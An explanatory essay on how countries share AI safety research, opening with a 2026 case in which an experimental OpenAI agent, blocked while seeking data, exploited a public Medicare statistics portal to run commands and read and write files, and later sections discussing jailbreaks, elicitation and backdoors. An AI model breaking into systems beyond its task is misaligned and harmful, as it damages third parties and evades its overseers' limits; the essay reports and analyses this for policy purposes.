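# Sharing AI safety research between countries: openness, security and secure platforms

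## What is AI safety research, and why would countries share it?

AI safety research is work on finding, measuring and reducing the harm that AI systems can cause through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Companies, universities and government bodies in many countries do this research, but a small number of firms build the most capable systems, and most countries have no such firm. Sharing the research internationally means giving a foreign government or laboratory access to test methods, results, warnings or, in the most extreme case, the systems themselves. Much of this material helps the recipient protect people, but some of it would also help an attacker or a rival state.

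In a 2026 incident in Australia, one side was slow to pass on information that the other needed.

### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. The model was an agent that could browse websites and run commands by itself. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays a company statement that one of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figure, it tried to reach non-public data at a national health statistics agency and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website where researchers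 look up totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password, and it read internal files and wrote files of its own.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out who knew what, and when, from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent got in unnoticed at around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian time, which was still 18 June in the United States, the date most accounts give. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing old training and evaluation runs. It began the review because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. It told Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address where members of the public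 report security flaws.

Australia was also slow to act. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard only nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a news site that here relies on the Guardian. Earlier that month, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. The public learned of it on 24 September.

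Earlier sharing could not have stopped the intrusion, since OpenAI itself did not know of it for nearly eight weeks. It could have mattered between 12 August and 10 September, when OpenAI knew of a hole in a government server that needed no password and the server's owner did not. In Victoria, OpenAI's agents had also found an exposed access key to a health agency's reporting system, which the agency could have cancelled if it had known. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke as saying that the usual gap between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. His figure is second-hand and may well be too dramatic, but even if the gap is much longer than ten hours, four weeks is a long time to leave such flaws open.

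The damage seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the portal was a dated system holding aggregate statistics, that OpenAI found no sign the agent had reached patient records, and that Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Earlier notice would have allowed about an extra month to repair a website of modest importance. It would also have helped researchers. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described an agent that met repeated blocks and found a way around them. With earlier notice, an AI institute could have started checking in August whether other companies' models do the same.

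OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). There is a trade-off between reporting early and reporting correctly, but in this case waiting did not produce an accurate report. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (such as passwords and keys), but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

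OpenAI's new reporting scheme might not have produced a faster public warning either. On 16 September the company published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports. The Australian case did not appear to be among them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI puts cases that affect a third party on what it calls its "Slow Track".

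On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. According to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, it said it would require AI companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. The reviewers' wording was weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes them as telling the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting. The government would receive reports under such a requirement, but it might not share them with anyone else.

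### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models at a given time. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. Most users never have a copy and instead send questions to a model that stays on a company's computers.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might check whether a model can break into a mock server, or whether it stops when a website refuses it access. A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the model's release, when the company can still fix the model or hold it back. The Medicare breach took place during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, so testing is itself risky when the model has live internet access. OpenAI has since blocked live access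 in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead.

Elicitation is the set of prompts, tools and settings that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. The same model may fail a task when simply asked to do it, but succeed when given a search tool, clearer instructions and ten attempts. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell which. Details of good elicitation methods help other testers measure what a model can do, but they also help people with bad intentions get more out of it.

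An AI institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute. Many were first called "AI safety institutes", or AISIs. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that the British and American institutes have more direct access to information because they are in the same jurisdictions as frontier companies. The British institute also has comparatively long experience and produces a good deal of knowledge itself, such as research methods. Institutes elsewhere may have capable staff but very little to examine.

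### What there is to share

The things that could pass from one country to another differ a great deal. With an example of each, they are:

- Standards: an agreement on which models to test and how to read the results.
- Test software: Inspect, the UK institute's platform for running evaluations.
- Research findings: an early result on a problem that another institute is also working on.
- Test questions: the tasks that show whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon.
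- Test results: a model's scores on those tasks, before or after its release.
- Access to a model: a connection through which a foreign institute can run its own tests while the company keeps the model.
- Incident reports: the email that OpenAI sent to Services Australia.
- Model weights: a complete copy of the model.

A company can close a connection it has opened, but it cannot take back a copy of the weights. Most of the other items fall between these two, and Thurnherr sorts them by how much harm a leak would do and how much of the content belongs to companies.

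Thurnherr's list of things worth exchanging includes shared definitions of an "AI incident", covering what qualifies, how much damage it takes, and what it means for an AI system to "cause" something. Such definitions can matter when an incident happens. When OpenAI wrote to Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", the message went to the usual inbox for vulnerability reports, which takes tip-offs from the public. If both sides had shared a category for "our agent broke into your system" and agreed who should receive such reports, the AI Safety Institute might not have waited nine days.

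### The case for sharing

Thurnherr gives three reasons why sharing with their counterparts would serve the British and American institutes' own interests. The first is consensus on standards. If every institute has its own tests and expectations, a company that operates in many countries has to satisfy them all, and reconciling them takes effort that could have gone into safety measures. Common standards also give developers less reason to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Thurnherr does not think that everything should converge. How much risk to accept may be a political decision that each country rightly makes for itself, but the likelihood of a given event is a matter of evidence, which institutes can pool.

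Her next reason is trust. Other governments may hold the two institutes more responsible for preventing harm because they have privileged access, and openness shows that the institutes take this seriously. It could also make closer cooperation easier later, if that becomes necessary. This is probably her weakest reason, because an institute could gain the trust of other governments but lose that of companies, which she herself warns may stop confiding in an institute that passes on too much.

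Her remaining reason is that both institutes have limited staff. If more institutes see methods, open questions and preliminary results early, they waste less time repeating others' work and can add to the field sooner.

The reasons so far depend on partners doing something useful with the research they receive. A further reason, that harm can cross borders, depends on this much less, if at all. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that a system developed in one country may do damage in another, and that no single state can manage such a risk alone. On this view, a country should want even its rivals to have certain safety techniques. The paper's historical example is the permissive action link, a device that prevents the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs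 for it with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An accidental detonation would have endangered both countries, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

Bucknall and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI, with a condition. A state could share a technique that reliably keeps a system from copying and improving itself without human approval, if sharing it lowers the overall risk and reveals no commercial or security secrets. The Medicare incident involved a model in an American company's research environment and a server in Australia, so it fits the argument that harm can cross borders. It is weaker evidence that sharing can meet the condition, because a warning about a hole in someone's own server is especially easy to share. The argument from cross-border harm strongly supports sharing warnings and safety techniques that can be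 used on their own, but it does not extend to sharing model weights.

Sharing also has drawbacks even if nothing leaks. Thurnherr names three, though she leaves them out of her scheme for deciding what to share. First, finding information, judging whether it can be shared and sending it takes staff time and money, and institutes are short of both. If partners come to expect information that does not exist yet, the institute has to produce that too. Second, shared methods can lead to a research "monoculture", in which everyone uses the same approach and nobody is in a position to notice its faults. Third, an institute that has persuaded several others to adopt its strategy or research agenda may find the strategy harder to correct, which she calls a lock-in effect.

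The worry about monoculture is in tension with her own argument from capacity. Sharing is supposed to reduce duplication, but in a young field some duplication helps people catch mistakes. If ten institutes run the same test questions on the same software, they have in effect tested a model once. A reasonable solution is to repeat only some kinds of work. It is useful for two or three teams to design separate tests for the same danger, but ten teams gain little by each writing software to record a model's answers. Pooling work does not guarantee speed either. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, the fusion project in which rival powers share the expense and the technical work, is nine years behind schedule, and that private startups are on track to overtake it.

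### Coordination and collaboration

Governments use "cooperation" for almost anything, from signing a statement to sharing a laboratory. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Coordination means that parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them separately and in parallel. Collaboration means that they pursue a shared goal jointly, as the American and British institutes did when they carried out a joint testing exercise. They acknowledge that scholars do not agree on these terms, and one-way gifts such as the permissive action link designs, which they also count as cooperation, do not fit neatly into either category. The distinction is still useful because countries can coordinate on a standard without showing each other anything secret, but to test a model together they have to agree on who can access the model, who sees the questions and who keeps the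 results.

The diplomacy began with coordination. In the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a 2023 summit in England, governments agreed that "many risks arising from AI are inherently international in nature" and that cooperation was the best way to address them. In Seoul in 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards beneficial uses. Bucknall and colleagues class this as coordination because it involved no joint effort to act on that intent. In November 2024, ten AI institutes and offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network, which has since changed its name). Participants at its first meeting committed to share findings, test results and technical tools with one another "as appropriate", leaving each participant to decide what was appropriate to share.

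## When does publishing a safety finding protect people, and when does it help attackers?

Publishing a finding gives it to everyone at once, including partner institutes, students, criminals and rival governments. The usual alternative is to share it only with a chosen group, such as the developer of the affected model and a few other institutes. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an early essay on the question, argued that complete secrecy and complete openness both looked bad, and that people could decide separately whether to share papers, data, code and plans. The decision is hardest for findings about dangers, because a good description of a danger helps both people who want to prevent it and people who want to cause it.

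### The case for open publication

Publishing a safety finding lets outsiders catch mistakes that colleagues miss. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, list this among the usual benefits of open science, along with wider access, reproduced results and faster progress. It is especially valuable in AI safety, where a test can measure something quite different from what its name suggests. Google DeepMind, for example, has reported scores on one part of a bias test called BBQ as evidence of safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, objected that the test's designers had included that part only for comparison, and that a model's score on it mostly reflects its general ability. They could check this because the test was public and anyone could download many of the models they ran it on. If ten institutes had kept the test to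 themselves, no outsider could have pointed out that they were misreading it.

Publication also reaches defenders whom the discoverer would not have thought to tell. In the Medicare case, Services Australia most needed the warning, but few lists of trusted AI researchers would include it. OpenAI knew whose server it was, so a direct message would have been enough. But when a flaw affects every company that has built a product on a given model, nobody can write to them all, and a public notice may be the only quick way to reach them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, cite a similar argument about software by the legal scholar Peter Swire. He argues that secrecy offers programmers little protection because they cannot hide flaws in their code for long, and that publicizing a flaw prompts somebody to fix it.

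For most of the world, publication is the only kind of sharing available. The Network started with ten members, and a country without an AI institute has nobody to put on a restricted mailing list. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a report by GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost double the previous year's number. GitHub also reported a surge of contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America, which it linked indirectly to the availability of open AI tools. These figures suggest that many capable developers work in places that no channel between institutes would reach, although they cover software and models and so don't prove that the same people would use safety findings.

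Openness also limits the power of the few organisations that hold the knowledge. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research gives outsiders some view of a laboratory's projects, which they need to hold it accountable. If only a company and two friendly institutes know how a model behaved in its tests, everyone else has to take their word for it, and all three may have reasons to keep quiet about embarrassing results.

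Bostrom also gives some reason to treat safety research differently from other AI research. He judges that openness about safety measures is plausibly good both for people alive now and for future generations, while openness about source code and scientific insights may well be bad in the long run. He calls the analysis preliminary, but it would be a strong argument for publishing nearly all safety findings if researchers could cleanly separate them from everything else.

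### The case for restriction

Wasil and colleagues point out that a laboratory can publish a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one, and that trying to hide it afterwards might even make things worse. This asymmetry is a reason to wait when people are very unsure how dangerous a finding is.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), the most widely used account of the subject, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea alone, because a well-prepared developer may work out the details, or may only need to learn that the thing is possible. An attention hazard can arise even from information that is already public. An attacker has to find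 out which of the countless ways to do harm are worth trying, so a warning that picks out the most potent ones saves them the search. The fact that information is already on the internet is therefore a weaker defence of publication than it sounds.

Secrecy can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices someone concealing an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. An institute that decides not to publish should therefore avoid announcing that it has a secret. Bostrom lists these hazards without trying to estimate how common or serious they are, so his paper helps people notice a risk but not measure it.

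Openness can also do harm without an attacker. If all developers have the same algorithms, their systems will be similarly capable, and the leader will find it hard to slow down. In Bostrom's hypothetical example, making an advanced system safe takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a less careful developer overtake it. Wasil and colleagues add that even if 90% of the groups building such systems are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to deploy a powerful model, and they receive the published research too. This argument is about AI research in general and applies to a safety finding only to the extent that the finding also makes systems more capable.

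### How a safety finding can do harm

Safety research sometimes improves an AI system's general abilities as a side effect. This gain is called capability spillover, and the usual example is training on human feedback. People compare pairs of a chatbot's answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model rates highly. The raters may prefer an answer that declines to help with a crime, but they also prefer answers that are correct, clear and on topic, so the training makes the chatbot more useful and easier to sell as well as better behaved.

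Bucknall and colleagues describe two reasons why a state might object to spillover from safety research into capabilities. Joint safety research could advance what the best systems anywhere can do, or it could help a rival catch up. A leading country may fear the latter even if it would welcome faster progress at home. Spillover also has an advantage that they do not dwell on. Companies will adopt a technique without government pressure if it makes models both safer and more useful, but some would avoid a safety technique that made models worse.

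Elicitation methods can help attackers much more directly. Researchers found that the instruction to "think step by step" made language models considerably better at many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have since written it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. Readers can use a short instruction like this without rebuilding anything, so it fits poorly with Krakovna's view that papers are less dangerous to share than code because others struggle to rebuild the code from the paper. If a paper explained how testers got a model to reveal dangerous knowledge that it normally withholds, a reader could copy the method.

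Safety tests are sensitive when they contain dangerous knowledge. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, experts have to write hard questions and supply the right answers. A test of hacking skill may rely on a software flaw that nobody has repaired yet. Bucknall and colleagues add that a study of what AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks may require detailed knowledge of those networks, which few governments would show to a rival. Tests of whether a model gives false or biased answers carry much less of this risk. But even harmless test questions become less useful once published, because developers may end up training their models on them, which inflates the models' scores.

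A result can also help an attacker even if it includes no method or dangerous facts. If an institute reports that a model refuses dangerous requests well in one field and badly in another, it shows attackers which field to target. Results about defences can help attackers too. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and a detector for its output. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, when the team ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept only those that passed, these were harder to detect unless the team trained the detector on many of them. Anyone with a copy of the detector can do the same filtering, which is a reason not to share it freely.

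### How closely do safety and capability scores move together?

Ren and colleagues tried to measure how closely safety test results track general capability, a question researchers had mostly debated without numbers. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary ability tests in areas such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single scale along which the models differed most. That scale accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and each model's position on it became its capability score. They compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. A result of 100% means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more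 capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people or an AI judge prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common false beliefs | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
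| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's own opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four tests in the table follow general ability about as closely as the ability tests follow each other. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests they examined have this problem. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety, and the reasons they give for it include public relations and winning grants. A government that asks a rival for "safety" research might have similar reasons to use the word too broadly.

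The figures are only indirect evidence of capability spillover, however. They show that larger and better models also score higher on certain safety tests, not that a technique invented for safety makes a model more capable. To test that, a researcher would have to apply the technique to one model and measure its general ability before and after. Work aimed at raising scores in the top half of the table seems hard to tell apart from ordinary AI development, so a country should probably share it only if it would also share ordinary AI research. Greater size alone does not seem to make a model better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), so work on this is needed more and probably carries less risk of spillover.

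I would not rely on the exact numbers. With 26 models, a correlation of around 30% in either direction is hard to distinguish from no correlation at all. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the relationships can change. Ren and colleagues think that some older tests of robustness may once have measured something separate and no longer do, and they recommend rechecking regularly. They also left out areas that had no well-established tests, including research on understanding what happens inside a model. A test can also have little to do with spillover and still be dangerous to share. The WMDP result shows that more capable models know more about weapons, but that does not justify publishing better questions on the subject.

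### Where AI differs from software

People who argue for publishing AI research often borrow from computer security, where researchers normally warn a program's maker about a flaw and announce it publicly some weeks later. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the comparison is sound. They consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether attackers could use it. The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". It gets wider when researchers release working code or model weights with the paper, because less skilled people can then use the result. Shevlane and Dafoe also consider whether defenders already know about the problem, how many more people would start looking for a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get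 everyone to adopt it.

Software does well on nearly all of these points. Flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers would probably have found them anyway. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. Physical locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher published how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Owners' only simple remedy was to replace the whole system. Locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility, but he came from computer security, where publishing such things was normal.

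Misuse of AI often exploits weaknesses that, unlike most software flaws, cannot be fixed with an update. In one case that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice. A detector might help in theory, but someone would have to monitor ordinary calls and deal with the false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their argument is theoretical and does not rest on measurements. They also leave out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, so a finding could harm security on balance and still be worth publishing.

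Their argument is most convincing for findings about what AI can do to society. Many safety findings are about a fault in one model, and then it matters where the model runs. If it runs only on the company's computers, the company can change it for all users at once, so it makes sense to follow the computer security practice of telling the company, giving it time, and then publishing. This makes less sense for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot change the downloaded copies. Özcan and colleagues add that training away the safeguards costs little, and that users sometimes weaken them by accident. Even when a company runs the model itself, it cannot always fix the fault completely, because new ways around safeguards keep appearing.

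The field debated this publicly in 2019, after OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February. The model wrote plausible text, and OpenAI held back the largest versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. It released them in stages, calling this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many people may be able to rebuild a model from a paper even when very few could have come up with the original idea. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. The episode shows that withholding the weights delayed access by months at most once the method was public, but it is weak evidence about findings whose method stays private.

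### Weighing the benefit against the risk

The choice between open publication and restricted sharing comes down to a simple comparison. Let *p* be the chance that someone misuses the finding and *H* the harm if they do. Open publication is better when its extra benefit is greater than

(*p*<sub>open</sub> − *p*<sub>restricted</sub>) × *H*

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an institute has found a weakness in several models. Publishing the finding would bring a benefit of 10. Sharing it only with a chosen group would bring 7, because the group includes most but not all of the people who could use it. The chance of misuse is 2% if the institute publishes and 0.5% if it does not, since the group might leak the finding or an attacker might discover the weakness independently. Publishing adds 3 to the benefit and 1.5 percentage points to the chance of misuse. If misuse would cause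 a harm of 100, the extra expected harm is 1.5, and the institute should publish. If it would cause a harm of 400, the extra expected harm is 6, and the institute should share the finding only with the group. The two options are equally good at a harm of 200.

Publishing a finding adds risk only to the extent that it raises the chance of misuse. Suppose attackers are likely to discover the weakness themselves, so the chance of misuse under restriction is 1.5% rather than 0.5%. Even with a harm of 400, publishing then adds only 2 to the expected harm, which is less than the extra benefit of 3. People often disagree about publishing because they estimate these quantities differently. Those who favour openness tend to think attackers will find the weakness anyway, while those who favour restriction tend to think the harm could be enormous.

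The formula assumes that an attack does the same harm whether or not the finding is published, which is often wrong for software. If publication leads everyone to install a repair, the harm from an attack might fall from 400 to 50. The expected harm is then 1 with publication (2% of 50) and 2 with restriction (0.5% of 400), so publishing is safer even before counting its other benefits. The imitated voice has no repair to install, so the harm stays at 400.

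Uncertainty about the harm favours waiting. If the institute thinks that 100 and 400 are equally likely, the average is 250, the extra expected harm is 3.75, and it should restrict the finding for now. If it later learns that the true figure is 100, it can still publish. However, nobody can measure a difference of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of a rare event, and an honest estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. The calculation cannot replace judgement, but it makes people state which number they disagree about.

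### How long does a secret last?

Keeping a finding secret is less useful if others will soon discover it. For findings about the most capable models, a rough guide to how soon that will happen is how far open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) lag behind the best closed ones. Once an open-weight model can do the same things, people who weren't given the finding can study the model, find the same weakness and remove the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the lag at about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected it to shrink. In July 2025, they wrote that open-weight models were catching up within a few months, but they found the signals mixed because DeepSeek's models had narrowed the gap while Meta's Llama 4 had disappointed. These estimates describe models from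 2025 and earlier, so they are only a loose guide to the lag at the end of 2026.

The invented example suggests that a short lag is a reason to put an end date on secrecy rather than to publish at once. Suppose the harm is 400, and the benefit and the danger would both build up evenly over two years, but the secret lasts only six months. Restriction then avoids a quarter of the extra expected harm, which is 1.5 instead of 6. An institute that never publishes gives up the whole extra benefit of 3 to avoid that 1.5, so it loses more than it gains. An institute that publishes after six months avoids the same 1.5 and gives up only 0.75. The length of the lag is also how long defenders have to prepare.

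Other findings stay dangerous for different lengths of time. A software flaw stops being dangerous once its owners have repaired it, whatever the state of AI. The details of how to make a pathogen more dangerous may stay dangerous for decades. An elicitation trick may be worthless within a year because developers have built it into their models. Some findings stop being secret because another laboratory publishes them first. Shevlane and Dafoe think that researchers should disregard this possibility and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is good advice for a field that can agree on rules, but an institute in one country cannot bind laboratories in another, so it would be odd for it to ignore what they might publish.

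### Publishing only part: the bird flu papers

Biologists have already argued over whether to publish a finding without its dangerous details. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, produced H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of humans. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those confirmed to have it. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Researchers and health officials with a good reason to see the full papers would get them separately.

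Nobody had a working system for sharing the details only with selected scientists. Someone would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, and how to stop them from passing the details on. Countries where the virus was circulating in poultry had a strong claim, since they could check their samples for the mutations. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind, backing publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

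The lack of a system for sharing the withheld details was only one reason for the reversal, so the case is an imperfect test of partial publication. The revised papers also made the danger look smaller. Fouchier's team, for example, clarified that its virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. But by then, months of argument had shown people around the world that the missing details were worth having, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. An AI institute that plans to leave dangerous details out of a paper should therefore decide who will receive them, and how, before it publishes the rest.

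## Which kinds of information can be shared, and with whom?

Tiered sharing means releasing different parts of a result to different groups according to how sensitive each part is. An institute that does this has to decide which parts to publish and which to send only to a chosen group. Two schemes can help, depending on the recipient. Thurnherr sorts individual items that the British and American institutes might send to friendly institutes in the Network, while Bucknall and colleagues sort whole areas of research that rival states might work on together.

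### Sorting items for partners

Thurnherr starts with an item that seems useful to share because it would build trust, capacity or consensus. She then asks two questions about it. Does it contain proprietary or otherwise sensitive material, such as a company's trade secrets? And if it leaked, could it advance research into more capable AI or increase risks to national security? The answer to each question is yes, no or unclear, and the two answers together settle what the institute should do:

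- If both answers are no, it shares the item with the whole Network by default. Thurnherr calls these items "no brainers".
- If at least one answer is unclear and neither is yes, it decides case by case, according to its own country's priorities.
- If either answer is yes, it does not share the item with the Network for now, although it may still share it with a trusted ally.

Of the nine possible pairs of answers, one leads to sharing by default, three to a case-by-case decision and five to withholding. The UK institute's test software, Inspect, passes easily because it is open-source and contains no company secrets. Model weights fail on both questions. Thurnherr classifies 14 kinds of information this way, and the table shows the main ones.

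| Item | Thurnherr's answer | Her reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing models and estimating risk | Share by default | They help institutes run and interpret tests in similar ways |
| Test software | Share by default | Other institutes can contribute sooner |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Share by default | They would make an international reporting system easier to set up |
| Detailed test methods, including tasks and elicitation | Case by case | More institutes could run the tests, but a leak would help attackers |
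| Pre-release test results, sent after release | Case by case | Much depends on the level of detail, and the developer may object |
| Pre-release test results, sent before release | Not with the whole Network | Competitors or rival states could profit from a leak |
| Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Not with the whole Network | They could reveal weaknesses and help someone steal a model |
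| Model weights, private datasets and algorithms | Not with the whole Network | A rival could catch up, or criminals could misuse the model |

How sensitive test results are depends on when they are shared as well as what they contain. Leaked scores help a competitor less after the company releases the model, because the competitor can then buy access and run its own tests.

Thurnherr's incident reports concern attacks on AI companies, and she thinks less detailed versions could go to the Network. In the Medicare breach, however, a company's model attacked somebody else. Anyone applying her questions would have withheld the details from the Network, since a leak would have shown attackers a vulnerability in a government server. That seems right, but her scheme doesn't cover sharing information with the victim, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have told Services Australia.

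Once an item counts as useful, the size of its benefit also makes no difference to whether it can be shared. An early warning that a model can shut down power grids would be treated the same as a mildly interesting score if a leak of either could raise security risks. Thurnherr allows sharing with a trusted ally, which reduces the problem but doesn't help a threatened country that isn't one of those allies.

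Shortly before the Network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) drew on an early version of Thurnherr's list in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They point out that sharing test results would inform institutes that have no models to test, but that companies which volunteer for testing may agree to less of it if they know the results will be shared. They suggest sharing methods of testing national security risks with more than a single ally but not the whole Network, in a group of institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence and have suitable security.

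### Sorting research areas for rivals

While a partner might leak information by accident, a rival may use it deliberately, so Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival. Joint research could advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, improve the rival's capabilities in particular, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to sabotage the other side, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both use. They rate four areas of research on each risk.

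| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

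Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as rules for reporting incidents. They are the most suitable kind of information to share, because writing them mostly means recording what everyone already knows and doesn't require access to the other side's systems. Bucknall and colleagues make some exceptions, such as detailed national security practices, which would reveal too much. Countries could agree on general requirements for protecting model weights, but each would have to keep its own security measures secret. States and companies also sometimes push for standards that favour their own industries, and political pressure can lower the scientific quality of the standards.

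Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the machines it runs on, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The risk is low because the two sides can agree beforehand which claims to check, so the inspector should learn little else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Rivals also have good reason to develop the methods together, since neither would readily trust a checking device the other had built alone.

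The exceptions for verification are more serious than those for protocols. Mathematical methods for proving that a system meets a specification may reveal properties that its developer did not know. Designing devices that check how computer chips are used may require detailed knowledge of those chips. Inspectors who visit a data centre may see how its owner protects it. A rival that helps build the checking system could hide a backdoor in it and then fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people to find flaws.

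Infrastructure rates worst because it has so many uses. A shared cluster of AI chips could run safety experiments or train a harmful system, although sharing it would also help each side notice what the other was doing. Evaluations are risky to share when they involve elicitation methods or expert knowledge of weapons and hacking. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. But research on whether tests are reliable carries less risk, and cooperation is especially useful for testing models in many languages.

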